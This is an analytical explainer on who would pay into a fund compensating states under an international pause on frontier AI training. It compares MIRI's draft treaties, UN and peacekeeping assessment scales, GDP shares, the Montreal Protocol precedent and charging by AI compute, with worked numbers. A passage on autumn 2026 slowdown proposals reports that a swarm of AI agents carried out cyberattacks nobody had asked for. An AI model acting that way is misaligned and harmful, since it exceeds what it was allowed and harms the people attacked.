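# Who would pay to compensate states under an international AI pause? Burden-sharing rules compared

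## What has to be paid for, and what do pause proposals say about who pays?

An AI pause is an international agreement to temporarily stop or cap the training of more capable frontier AI systems. Frontier systems are those at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Supporters argue that AI capabilities are growing faster than methods for controlling AI systems, and that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone.

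The losses from an international AI pause would be uneven. A country with leading AI companies and large data centres would give up expected income and perhaps military advantage, while a country with neither would mostly give up the later benefits of better AI. One way to persuade the countries that would lose most to join is a compensation fund, which some or all parties would pay into to offset states' losses from the pause. Any such fund needs a burden-sharing rule, a formula or principle that sets each payer's share. Options range from the scale used to set UN membership dues to levies on AI companies. No such fund exists, so the evidence on how one might work comes from draft pause agreements and from how states have financed other common projects.

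### What a pause would stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI, has written two unusually detailed drafts of a pause agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a web text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer paper by MIRI's technical governance team.

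The technical core is nearly the same in both. The drafters would ban any new training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 could go ahead under supervision, and smaller ones would need no permission. The cap is lower than the training compute of two models that anyone could download in 2025. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.

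A cap on training would not stay effective for long if researchers kept finding ways to get more out of each operation, so both drafts also restrict research. The restricted research includes work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips and advances in making them. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

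Under a pause, people could still use existing models, chip factories could keep producing under supervision, and the proposal leaves room for exceptions such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But under the web draft, inspectors could slow chips down or restrict the connections between them to distinguish running a model from training one, and owners would have to switch off their hardware if no method of checking gave enough assurance.

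Most of the loss to be compensated lies in the future. A developer that still sells access to its current model keeps that revenue but loses whatever its next models would have earned, which nobody can observe. Some losses would be immediate and easier to document, such as data centres built for training runs that are now illegal, or a chip designer's unfinished next product. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement forgoes useful capabilities, gives up the American lead in AI and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They also expect that a halt could last decades, so compensation could mean annual payments throughout that time, which is a very different undertaking from a single settlement.

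### Three bills

Discussions of "funding" a pause tend to run together three bills that differ greatly in size and in who has reason to pay them.

The smallest cost is running the agency that administers the agreement, which includes staff, offices, meetings and legal work. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), a review for the legal publication Lawfare, uses the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what an AI body would cost depending on its job. Those budgets range from about $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to $3 billion for the International Space Station.

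| Job of the AI body | Curl's estimate of annual cost |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
| Political coordination | $50 million to $500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing systemic risk and responding to crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Sharing benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion |

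An agency for a pause comes closest to the third row. Its usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

The second cost is verification, which means checking that nobody is training a forbidden model. Curl gives no separate figure for it, and his range for enforcing standards may be too low for what MIRI proposes. The web draft provides for continuous on-site checks at every declared cluster of chips, tracking of new chips from the factory onwards, and up to 20 short-notice inspections per country each year. The agency would also research better monitoring technology. States would bear some verification costs directly. Each would have to find its own chips and consolidate them within 120 days, and set up a domestic body to police research, and the web draft has no clause to reimburse them. States with many chips would therefore bear more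 of the verification cost even before agreeing on a burden-sharing rule. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China also run their own parallel checks on each other, presumably at their own expense.

The third bill, compensation for losses, moves money from some states to others, whereas the first two pay for a service that every party uses. Compensation is also likely to be far larger. There is no agreed estimate of what a pause would cost each state, so the worked examples here and in later sections use an illustrative fund of $100 billion a year. The figure is convenient because each billion is one per cent of the fund, but it is not a forecast of losses.

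The illustrative fund is 200 times the top of Curl's range for a body that enforces standards. A state with a 20 per cent share would pay $100 million a year towards an agency that costs $500 million, which is a tiny part of a large government's budget. The same share of the illustrative fund is $20 billion a year. States could therefore accept a burden-sharing rule for the agency without much argument but find the same rule unacceptable for the fund.

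### Shares, compensation and net position

A little notation keeps the later comparisons straight. Let F be the size of the fund in a given year. Each payer has a share s of it, and the shares add up to 1. Each state also receives compensation c, which is zero for many of them. A state's net position is what it receives minus what it pays:

net position = c − sF

A state is a net recipient if the result is positive and a net payer if it is negative. If only states pay in, and the fund pays out everything it collects, the net positions add up to zero. A burden-sharing rule settles only s. The size of each c is a separate question, so two parties can agree on one and disagree about the other.

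Suppose three states lose $100 billion a year between them and the fund compensates every loss in full.

| State | Loss from the pause ($bn) | Share s | Receives c ($bn) | Pays sF ($bn) | Net position ($bn) | Loss it still bears ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25% | 60 | 25 | +35 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 35% | 40 | 35 | +5 | 35 |
| C | 0 | 40% | 0 | 40 | −40 | 40 |

The last column matters most. The pause costs these three states $100 billion whether or not they set up a fund, because a fund only redistributes the loss. With full compensation, a state still bears exactly sF, regardless of its original loss. State A, for example, loses the most and ends up bearing the least. The burden-sharing rule alone therefore decides who finally pays for the pause. With partial compensation, a state's original loss still affects how much it bears, and the rule decides correspondingly less.

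The table leaves out the value of the safety that the pause would provide, which may make taking part worthwhile even for state C. It also treats payers and recipients as mostly different states, although the leading AI power would probably be among both the largest payers and the largest recipients. Both complications are discussed later.

### Who pays under the existing proposals

Both MIRI drafts contain a funding clause, in Article III of each, and the two clauses are strikingly different.

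Under the web draft, every party pays. The agency's regular budget comes from assessed contributions, which members must pay, on a scale "derived from the UN assessment scale". The UN scale sets each state's percentage share based on adjusted national income. The agency's Executive Council would set a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling matters most to the richest members, because other members must make up whatever it saves them. The Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide by majority with one vote each, so the largest payers could be outvoted on their own ceiling. States could also make voluntary contributions for safety research and for helping members build their capacity to use safe AI. This voluntary capacity-building support is the closest thing in the web draft to a payment from one member to another.

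In the paper version, most parties pay nothing towards the regular budget. Scher and colleagues assign it to the members of the Executive Council alone, on a scale the Council sets. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. They could split the cost equally, by national income or in some other way, and either could refuse any proposed split. The paper gives these two countries decision-making power over the agreement because they host most frontier development. A state that later wanted a seat would presumably have to start contributing to the budget.

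Either clause would probably work for an agency costing a few hundred million dollars. But both cover the regular budget, and neither was written with compensation in mind. If they were extended to compensation, the third bill, the choice between them would matter a great deal. If the United States and China had to finance the whole illustrative fund, the two countries with the most frontier development to give up could not, together, receive any net compensation. At best they would break even, and only if every dollar came back to one or the other of them. Under the web draft's clause, other states would also contribute, so net compensation for the two would be arithmetically possible.

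Neither draft provides for compensation, partly because both treat superintelligent AI as likely to kill everyone. On that view, a state that helps to prevent it already benefits from doing so, and Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign up once they understand the danger. Both drafts also put pressure on outsiders by denying them AI chips. The paper version adds security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, as well as economic sanctions for reluctant states. These measures could work well on a small state that depends on imported chips. They are less convincing for large states, and Scher and colleagues concede that states with substantial economic and military resources will join only if the agreement suits their national security and economic interests. A government that puts the risk at one per cent, or thinks it can manage the risk, will want to know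 what it would get in return for stopping.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) comes closer to a principle of compensation, though it proposes regulation rather than a pause. States led by the US and its democratic allies would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members. O'Keefe links these commitments explicitly. Shared benefits would compensate members for the burdens of regulation, and the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI "by default" would be obliged to contribute, especially for the sake of members in the Global South. The benefits could include subsidised access to models, computing capacity for running them, training and cash, and O'Keefe wants the recipients to take the lead in saying what they would find attractive. He also warns that a state might take shared chips or models and then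 leave the agreement. This danger seems smaller with cash, because the payers can stop the next instalment.

This principle covers who should pay but not how much. O'Keefe notes that arms control bodies have persistently been short of money and leaves the design of a funding mechanism to future work. The principle is also hard to apply to a pause. In *Chips for Peace*, the leading AI states keep developing AI, grow richer, and pass on some of the proceeds. A pause would cut off much of that growth. The states that would gain most without an agreement would then lose most from it, so O'Keefe's natural contributors would become the natural claimants. They would still earn money from existing models, so the principle still gives some reason for them to contribute, but it no longer settles whether they should pay or be compensated.

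The wider literature on sharing the benefits of AI has the same orientation. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) list three ways to spread the gains: sharing the resources for development, sharing access to finished systems, and transferring tax revenue or part of AI companies' profits. They observe that states could encourage others to join an agreement by tying these benefits to compliance with safety rules. But they start from the concern that low- and middle-income countries may miss out on a boom, which is a different problem from paying a rich country to forgo one.

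Curl's review describes three ways international bodies are funded, each with a known weakness: mandatory assessments, voluntary contributions and income they earn themselves. Governments dislike assessments because they are recurring costs outside their direct control. Curl thinks governments accept them more readily when the charge reflects how much they benefit from membership, as with the International Maritime Organization, which charges by merchant tonnage. Voluntary contributions are easier to raise but can also be withdrawn more easily. They made up over 75 per cent of the World Health Organization's budget and 95 per cent of the International Organization for Migration's in 2024. Curl reports that some observers suspect the WHO was slower to declare a global emergency over the coronavirus because it feared losing Chinese contributions. He concludes that an AI body should be able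 to perform its core functions without any voluntary contributions.

That test is demanding for a compensation fund. If some states agreed to pause only because others promised to pay them, the payments would be a core function, and on Curl's reasoning they would have to come from assessments. Governments resist assessments more than any other source of funding, and the sums would be hundreds of times larger than those in his examples. The agency's own income would hardly help. Curl suggests charging about 45 AI companies some $200,000 each for safety audits, which he estimates would raise roughly $10 million a year. That is one ten-thousandth of the illustrative fund, and a levy on developers large enough to matter would be a tax rather than a fee.

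None of these works gives a formula for each state's share of a compensation fund, or for what a state that paused would receive from it. The two MIRI clauses cover only the regular budget. O'Keefe says who should contribute but not how much, and Curl's advice is about keeping an organisation solvent.

### Slowdown proposals in autumn 2026

In September 2026, the idea of slowing AI down gained support from the heads of leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower improvement because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. He added that pacing does not mean halting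 model training.

Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* for the Associated Press, describe several levels of Amodei's global step. The easiest is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release is harder, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself is harder still, and a "full pacing, or even 'pause'" is the hardest. Compensation would presumably rise with each level, with large claims arising only at the last. A ban on bioweapons costs a law-abiding state almost nothing, and Amodei thinks a speed limit would give up relatively little strategic advantage.

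Sam Altman of OpenAI also backed pacing and said that its significant costs were worth paying. Outside the industry, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute was more doubtful. She told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between countries was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

Neither the US nor China, the two governments that matter most, took up the plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, treating AI leadership as a contest with China, and Congress remained divided (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). China's reaction was also hostile (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In the essay proposing the plan, Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. For Beijing, this was close to the opposite of compensation, since China would have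 to accept restraint while still being denied the hardware.

During Xi Jinping's state visit in late September, the US and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The announcements from both capitals, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use almost identical words to describe the dialogue's purpose, which is to exchange views on risks and benefits and provide a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The stated aims include neither a cap on training nor any payment. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury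 Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun.

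## What would each state pay under the UN scale or by share of world income?

The web version of MIRI's treaty would base members' dues on the UN scale, a natural starting point because UN members already pay by it. The scale rests on ability to pay, the principle that richer parties should pay more of a shared cost. In the resolution that set the current shares, *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), the UN General Assembly reaffirmed as a "fundamental principle" that members should divide expenses "broadly according to capacity to pay".

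### The case for ability to pay

A thousand dollars matters much more to a poor household than to a rich one, so if fairness means asking for similar sacrifices, payments have to rise with income. This moral argument implies that a rich country should give up a larger fraction of its income than a poor one, rather than the same percentage.

A more practical argument for basing shares on national income is especially strong for AI, because governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, who is responsible for the danger and who would gain from a pause. They disagree much less about national income, which statisticians have measured for decades under common standards. Two governments could accept the same table of shares even if one put the risk of catastrophe at one per cent and the other at fifty.

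But ability to pay is only a way to divide a bill, not a reason for states to owe one. UN members accepted a duty to bear the organisation's expenses when they signed its Charter, and the scale divides those expenses among them. No such agreement exists for a compensation fund. Japan's finance minister could agree that Japan is rich and still ask why that obliges it to compensate for American or Chinese losses. Supporters of the principle therefore need another argument, most likely that the pause protects everyone and its costs are a shared expense.

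### From national income to a UN share

A UN committee of 18 experts prepares the scale, and its *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) sets out the calculation. The calculation starts from gross national income (GNI), the income of a country's residents, including what they earn abroad.

The UN runs the whole calculation twice, once with average income over three years and once over six, and takes the mean of the two results. For the 2025–2027 scale, the periods were 2020–2022 and 2017–2022. The method is a compromise reached in 2000 between states that wanted a short period and states that wanted a long one. UN statisticians told the Committee that the choice of period affects the outcome more than any other element.

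The UN converts incomes to dollars at each year's average market exchange rates. It makes exceptions where those rates would badly distort a country's income. For the current scale, the Committee chose inflation-adjusted rates for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela.

Under the UN scale, countries below the World Bank's high-income line may subtract 12.5 per cent of their external debt from each year's income, which assumes they repay it over eight years. The adjustment shifts only 0.766 percentage points of the scale. Some Committee members objected that most of the relief goes to upper-middle-income countries, including some that are themselves large lenders.

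**Low income per head.** This adjustment matters about ten times as much. Let T be average income per head across all UN members and y a country's own income per head after the debt adjustment. If y is below T, the country's share falls by

discount = 0.80 × (1 − y/T)

The threshold T was $11,897 in the three-year run and $11,473 in the six-year run. India's share falls by about 66 per cent at this step, which implies an income per head of roughly a sixth of the threshold. States above the threshold, except the United States, cover the reductions for poorer states in proportion to their incomes.

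Under the UN scale, every member pays at least 0.001 per cent of the total and at most 22 per cent. States on the UN's list of least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent. After applying each limit, the UN spreads the difference over most of the other members.

The Committee's figures trace each state through the process. All the numbers below are percentages of the total.

| State | Share of world income | After debt | After low-income relief | After floor and poorest-country cap | Final share, after ceiling |
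|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 22.000 |
| China | 18.448 | 18.354 | 19.319 | 19.374 | 20.004 |
| Japan | 5.500 | 5.568 | 6.595 | 6.614 | 6.930 |
| Germany | 4.521 | 4.576 | 5.416 | 5.431 | 5.692 |
| India | 3.153 | 3.112 | 1.052 | 1.055 | 1.106 |
| Brazil | 1.864 | 1.809 | 1.343 | 1.346 | 1.411 |
| Bangladesh | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.169 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

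The figures in the last column are also each state's annual payment to the illustrative fund, in billions of dollars. The United States would pay $22 billion a year, China $20 billion, Japan $6.9 billion and Germany $5.7 billion. India would pay $1.1 billion and Bangladesh $10 million.

Japan and Germany would pay about 26 per cent more than their shares of world income, as would most other rich countries. The United States would pay 12 per cent less.

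China's income per head averaged $11,683 over the period, against $11,685 for the world, which puts it almost exactly at the threshold between states that receive low-income relief and states that pay for it. The relief step raised China's share by about 5 per cent and Japan's by 18 per cent, which suggests that China fell just below the threshold in the six-year run and above it in the three-year run. In the 2022–2024 scale, China was still a clear beneficiary and paid 15.254 per cent. Its share of world income then rose by about a tenth, but its UN share rose by almost a third, because it lost most of its discount and began to fund other countries' discounts. On the illustrative fund, its payment would rise from $15.3 billion to $20 billion. The Committee has for years discussed ways to smooth the jump at the threshold but has not agreed on one.

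The floor was also designed for much smaller sums. A state at the floor paid $31,509 towards the UN's regular budget in 2024, which the Committee regarded as within every member's means. The same state would owe the illustrative fund $1 million a year, about 32 times as much. That is a real expense for a Pacific island state with a tiny economy, so a compensation fund could reasonably drop the floor.

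### What the ceiling saves the United States

The ceiling is the one part of the formula that directly contradicts ability to pay, and only one country benefits from it. The scale has had a ceiling from the beginning, which fell from 39.89 per cent in 1946 to 25 per cent in the 1970s and has been 22 per cent since 2001. The General Assembly sets the figure through political bargaining.

By the Committee's figures, the ceiling cuts the United States' share by 3.283 percentage points, or $3.3 billion a year on the illustrative fund. The full saving is larger, because the UN also excuses the United States from its part of the low-income relief on the grounds that the ceiling would cancel that charge anyway. In the six-year run, sharing the relief among all states above the threshold would add 13.6 per cent to each one's share. An addition of that size would raise the United States' share before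 the ceiling to about 28.7 per cent, and its saving to $6.7 billion a year. The addition would be smaller in the three-year run, so the full saving is probably between $3.3 billion and $6.7 billion.

China absorbs the largest part of the difference. The last step adds 0.630 percentage points to its share, or $630 million. Japan pays an extra $316 million, Germany $261 million, the United Kingdom $183 million and France $176 million. Even India pays an extra $51 million. These sums are small relative to the fund, but they would be politically awkward because China would contribute the most to a discount for the United States, in an agreement where each suspects the other of seeking an advantage.

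The usual argument for a ceiling is that an organisation should not depend too heavily on one government. Such dependence would be riskier for a compensation fund than for most organisations, because a missed payment could give a state that had stopped its AI development a reason to start again. However, a 22 per cent ceiling offers only modest protection. GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026) traces a significant part of the UN's funding problem to a handful of countries, with the United States and China together responsible for 42 per cent of the regular budget.

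Other rich states have also sought a ceiling. Some Committee members proposed that no state should pay more than 20 per cent above its share of world income, which would cut Japan's payment to the illustrative fund from $6.9 billion to $6.6 billion. Other members opposed the proposal because, as long as the American ceiling stayed in place, China or poorer states that now receive discounts would have to make up the difference.

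### The peacekeeping scale

For peacekeeping, the UN gives poorer and middle-income states a discount on their regular share, and the five permanent members of the Security Council make up the difference in proportion to their own shares. *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (United Nations, 2024) lists the rates. For 2025, each permanent member paid about 18.9 per cent more than its regular share.

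| State | Regular scale ($bn) | Peacekeeping scale, 2025 ($bn) | Difference ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.00 | 26.16 | +4.16 |
| China | 20.00 | 23.79 | +3.78 |
| United Kingdom | 3.99 | 4.75 | +0.75 |
| France | 3.86 | 4.59 | +0.73 |
| Russia | 2.09 | 2.49 | +0.40 |
| Japan | 6.93 | 6.93 | 0 |
| Germany | 5.69 | 5.69 | 0 |
| Brazil | 1.41 | 0.28 | −1.13 |
| India | 1.11 | 0.22 | −0.88 |

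The usual justification for the surcharge is that the permanent members have a special responsibility for peace and security, along with the power to veto Security Council decisions. A similar argument could apply to a pause, because MIRI's web draft gives the same five states permanent seats on the Executive Council, and a state that wants a guaranteed seat could fairly pay more for it. The surcharge would also raise the combined share of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, from 42 per cent of the illustrative fund to almost exactly half.

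The 22 per cent ceiling also does not apply to every UN assessment, since the peacekeeping scale charges the United States more than 26 per cent for collective security. The United States has not paid everything it owes, however. A transfer of $725 million that Washington proposed in August 2026 came to less than a fifth of its UN arrears, according to The Express Tribune's *US to pay $725m towards massive UN debt* (2026).

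However, the surcharge is a far from perfect fit for AI, because the five permanent seats reflect the outcome of the Second World War. Russia, France and the United Kingdom would pay it even though the agreement would constrain them much less than it would constrain the two leaders in AI. Japan and Germany would pay no surcharge, although each has a larger economy than any of those three.

### Plain shares of world output

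Mandeep Tiwana of the civil-society alliance CIVICUS, quoted in Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget is also the Biggest Single Defaulter* (2025), called the UN's present arrangements "confusing and bureaucratic" and wanted each state simply to pay a small percentage of its national income. A fund could apply much the same rule to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, because GDP figures are available sooner and in more detail.

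If states paid by share of world income, raising $100 billion in 2026 would take about 0.08 per cent of each country's GDP, or $8 for every $10,000. This rate is based on International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections from October 2025, reported in Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*, which put GDP at $31.8 trillion for the United States, $20.7 trillion for China and $123.6 trillion for the world. Under the UN scale, the share of GDP each country paid would vary widely.

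| State | Share of 2026 GDP at market rates | Bill by GDP share ($bn) | Bill under UN scale ($bn) | UN bill per $10,000 of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.7% | 25.7 | 22.0 | $6.90 |
| China | 16.7% | 16.7 | 20.0 | $9.70 |
| Germany | 4.3% | 4.3 | 5.7 | $10.70 |
| India | 3.6% | 3.6 | 1.1 | $2.50 |
| Japan | 3.6% | 3.6 | 6.9 | $15.50 |

The United States would pay $2 billion a year more than China under the UN scale and $9 billion more if states paid in proportion to GDP. Switching from the UN scale to GDP shares would cut China's bill by $3.3 billion a year and raise the American bill by $3.7 billion. India's bill would more than triple because it would lose the low-income discount.

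The shares change again at purchasing-power parity (PPP), which corrects for differences in price levels between countries. Prices are lower in India than in the United States, for example, so market exchange rates understate how much India produces. The World Bank's *ICP 2021*, a global price comparison, found that high prices inflate the high-income countries' combined share of world GDP at market rates by nearly 16 percentage points. Statistics Times' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026) puts the PPP shares for 2026 at 19.8 per cent for China, 14.5 per cent for the United States and 8.73 per cent for India.

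On this basis China would become the largest payer, at $19.8 billion, and the American bill would fall to $14.5 billion. India would owe $8.7 billion, nearly eight times its bill under the UN scale. Governments that like PPP figures for other purposes might not want them used to set payments. EAC-PM's *The World in PPP* (2026), written by economic advisers to India's prime minister, uses the method because it gives "a very vivid picture" of how countries' relative positions are changing.

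Market exchange rates are a better choice for a compensation fund than purchasing power parity (PPP). The fund would collect and pay out dollars or another hard currency, and India has to buy those dollars at the market rate, however low its local prices are. PPP is a good guide to living standards, but using it to compare whole economies raises poor countries' bills because their prices are low. An ability-to-pay rule should apply PPP only to income per head, to decide which countries count as poor. The United States would have an interest in arguing for comparing whole economies at PPP, since that would lower its share.

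### Old data and an AI boom

The UN scale for 2025–2027 uses no data later than 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, so the calculation leaves out almost all of the commercial AI boom. The data are old because statistics arrive about two years late and the General Assembly then fixes the scale for three years. By 2027 the newest figures will be five years old and the oldest will be ten.

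Japan's share of the world economy, for example, has fallen in that time from 5.5 per cent of world income in the base years to 3.6 per cent of projected world GDP in 2026, partly because the yen has weakened. The two figures use slightly different measures, but that explains little of the fall. Japan's UN bill is still based on the earlier, higher share.

A body that borrows the UN scale can lag further behind than the UN itself. In November 2025 the UN was assessing China at 20.004 per cent, but *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), lists China at 15.256 per cent, close to its share in the previous UN scale. A similar lag in a compensation fund would save China $4.7 billion a year, which the other contributors would have to cover.

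The 22 per cent ceiling makes the lag almost irrelevant to the American bill, even though US spending on technology was still expanding strongly at the end of 2025, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). On the old data, the United States' share was already above 22 per cent before the cap, and it would still pay 22 per cent if AI doubled its economy. All other members together would still owe 78 per cent, out of a smaller share of world income. An American AI boom would therefore raise the burden on other countries relative to their means, and more recent data alone would not fix this.

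For every state below the ceiling, a pause would reverse the effect of the lag. If a pause began in 2027, the next scale, for 2028–2030, would use incomes up to 2025. If a country's AI industry had grown quickly in 2024 and 2025, its share would rise just as the pause stopped that growth.

The UN could recalculate the scale each year, and the Committee has considered this repeatedly since 1997. Supporters say it would better reflect what states can currently afford. Opponents say it would make national budgets less predictable and require the General Assembly to approve a new scale every year. The opponents probably have the better case for the UN, where the sums are small. A state with a $20 billion bill would have much stronger reasons to want both the latest figures and some warning before the bill changed. A compensation fund could drop the six-year average and recalculate annually, with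 a limit on how much any state's bill could change in one year. The UN introduced such limits in 1986 but phased them out because they created their own distortions.

### If only developed states paid

Under the UN scale, Ethiopia would pay $10 million a year to help compensate the United States. The sum is small, but many governments would find the idea hard to defend. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, avoided this problem by keeping the UN scale but requiring fewer countries to pay.

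The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund covers the extra costs that developing countries incur when they give up ozone-depleting chemicals. It is one of the closest precedents for paying states to forgo a technology, although it handles hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than a hundred billion. Developed countries contribute according to the UN scale, rescaled so that their shares add up to 100 per cent while keeping the 22 per cent ceiling. Developing countries whose use of the main chemicals was low enough when the controls began are eligible for money and don't have to contribute.

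The parties on the developed list together hold about 65 per cent of the current UN scale, so their shares must grow by about half to cover the whole fund. The table applies that list to the illustrative fund, with and without the ceiling, and then adds China.

| State | All UN members pay ($bn) | Developed list, no ceiling ($bn) | Developed list, 22% ceiling ($bn) | Developed list plus China, 22% ceiling ($bn) |
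|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0 | 34.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| China | 20.0 | 0 | 0 | 22.0 |
| Japan | 6.9 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Germany | 5.7 | 8.8 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

With the ceiling in place, the United States pays $22 billion whether or not China is on the list. China's absence would affect Japan and Germany most, and together they would pay about $6.5 billion more a year. Without a ceiling, the American bill would rise to $34 billion.

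The Montreal list treats China as a developing country, and China has been one of the fund's main recipients. Copying the list for a pause would let the second AI power claim compensation without paying anything in, which the US Congress seems very unlikely to approve. China would have some grounds to reply that its income per head is only about the world average and that the UN still counts it among the countries eligible for debt relief. Some Committee members have gone further and asked for a cap on developing countries' shares, expressly including China's.

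Whether China counts as wealthy depends on whether wealth means income per head or total resources. As a moral principle, ability to pay is mostly about people, and a given payment would burden the average Chinese citizen much more than the average American. But the fund would charge states, and China could pay $20 billion, which is about 0.1% of its $20.7 trillion economy. The UN formula reflects both considerations, so it is a better model for China than a list that requires full payment or none. A fund that preferred a list could set a threshold of income per head and gradually raise the fraction of the full share that states pay as they cross it.

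Fixed lists also go out of date. The Montreal Protocol still classes South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as developing, although all three are now rich. South Korea alone would owe the illustrative fund $2.3 billion under the UN scale.

### Income, responsibility and gain

The main objection to all these scales is that income has little to do with AI. A dollar Japan earns from cars raises its bill as much as a dollar the United States earns from frontier models. Japan and Germany would together pay $12.6 billion a year under the UN scale, though neither has a developer that rivals the leading American and Chinese companies. The United Arab Emirates, which has invested heavily in AI data centres, would pay $574 million.

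Income and responsibility coincide to some extent, because the two largest economies are also the two leading AI powers. Together they would pay 42 per cent of the fund under the UN scale or by market GDP, half under the peacekeeping scale and about a third by GDP at PPP. The rest of the world would pay at least half under every scale, though it has built much less than half of frontier AI. If those who create a risk should pay to reduce it, that division is clearly wrong.

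Defenders of ability to pay can answer that societies fund many protections without asking who caused the danger. General taxation funds the fire service, for example, and households at higher risk of fire do not pay more for it. This argument works well for funding the agency and its inspectors. It is weaker for compensation, because much of the money would go to the states that were building the dangerous systems. That resembles neighbours paying the owner of a fireworks factory to close it. They may decide that the closure is worth the money, but their incomes do not explain why they should pay instead of the owner.

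The objection is less convincing about who gains. If the pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere, India would receive more than a sixth of the benefit, counted in lives, while paying 1.1 per cent of the fund. Economists more often measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, and richer people can pay more for the same reduction in risk. By that measure, a country's benefit rises roughly with its income, so its share of world GDP is a tolerable estimate of its share of the benefit. The estimate fails where the pause affects countries differently, for instance by preserving one country's military lead.

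Subtracting a state's losses from its income would barely change its contribution under any of these scales. The UN already subtracts debt from income before it calculates shares, and a compensation fund could treat losses from the pause in the same way. If the United States bore the entire $100 billion loss itself, its share of world GDP would fall from 25.73 to 25.67 per cent and its contribution would fall by about $60 million. Since even a loss large enough to decide whether a government signs the agreement would have so little effect on its contribution, the fund would have to account for losses in the payments it makes to states.

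## Should states pay in proportion to their AI computing power?

Charging states by their share of the world's AI compute would address the complaint that income has little to do with AI. Compute is the processing capacity of specialised AI chips, often counted in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. Under this rule, the United States would owe more if a new data centre opened there, but Japan's car exports would not affect its bill.

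*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The United States would therefore pay $72 billion a year into the illustrative fund, compared with $22 billion under the UN scale. China's bill would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion, and the rest of the world's from $58 billion to $18 billion.

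### The case for charging by compute

This rule follows the "contributor pays" principle, known in environmental policy as "polluter pays", which holds that those who create a risk should pay to reduce it. A factory that pollutes a river keeps the profits while people downstream bear the harm, so it seems fair to make the factory pay. Charging it for the damage also gives it a reason to pollute less.

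Compute is a natural measure of who creates the risk from frontier AI. Scher and colleagues note that frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are much easier to count than ideas or researchers. The agency running a pause would have to find and monitor these chips anyway, so the fund could use the agency's records.

Some international bodies already charge members by activity. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) uses merchant tonnage, and Curl points out that the World Trade Organization uses each member's share of trade. He suggests that a joint AI research body could charge by the number of researchers from each country. If the physics laboratory CERN did this, Italy, with 16.1 per cent of personnel, would pay more than Germany, with 9.3 per cent.

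These precedents support contributor pays less than they seem to. Shipping and trading nations pay more because they gain more from these organisations, whereas a state with many AI chips would pay because its chips create a danger, and the pause would make them less valuable. IMO dues also depend on a state's economic strength, not just its registered fleet, according to Lloyd's List's *The Daily View*. IMO members contributed only £35.58 million in 2024, according to Ships and Ports' *IMO to Spend £86.88m in 2026 and 2027*, and the illustrative fund is about two thousand times larger.

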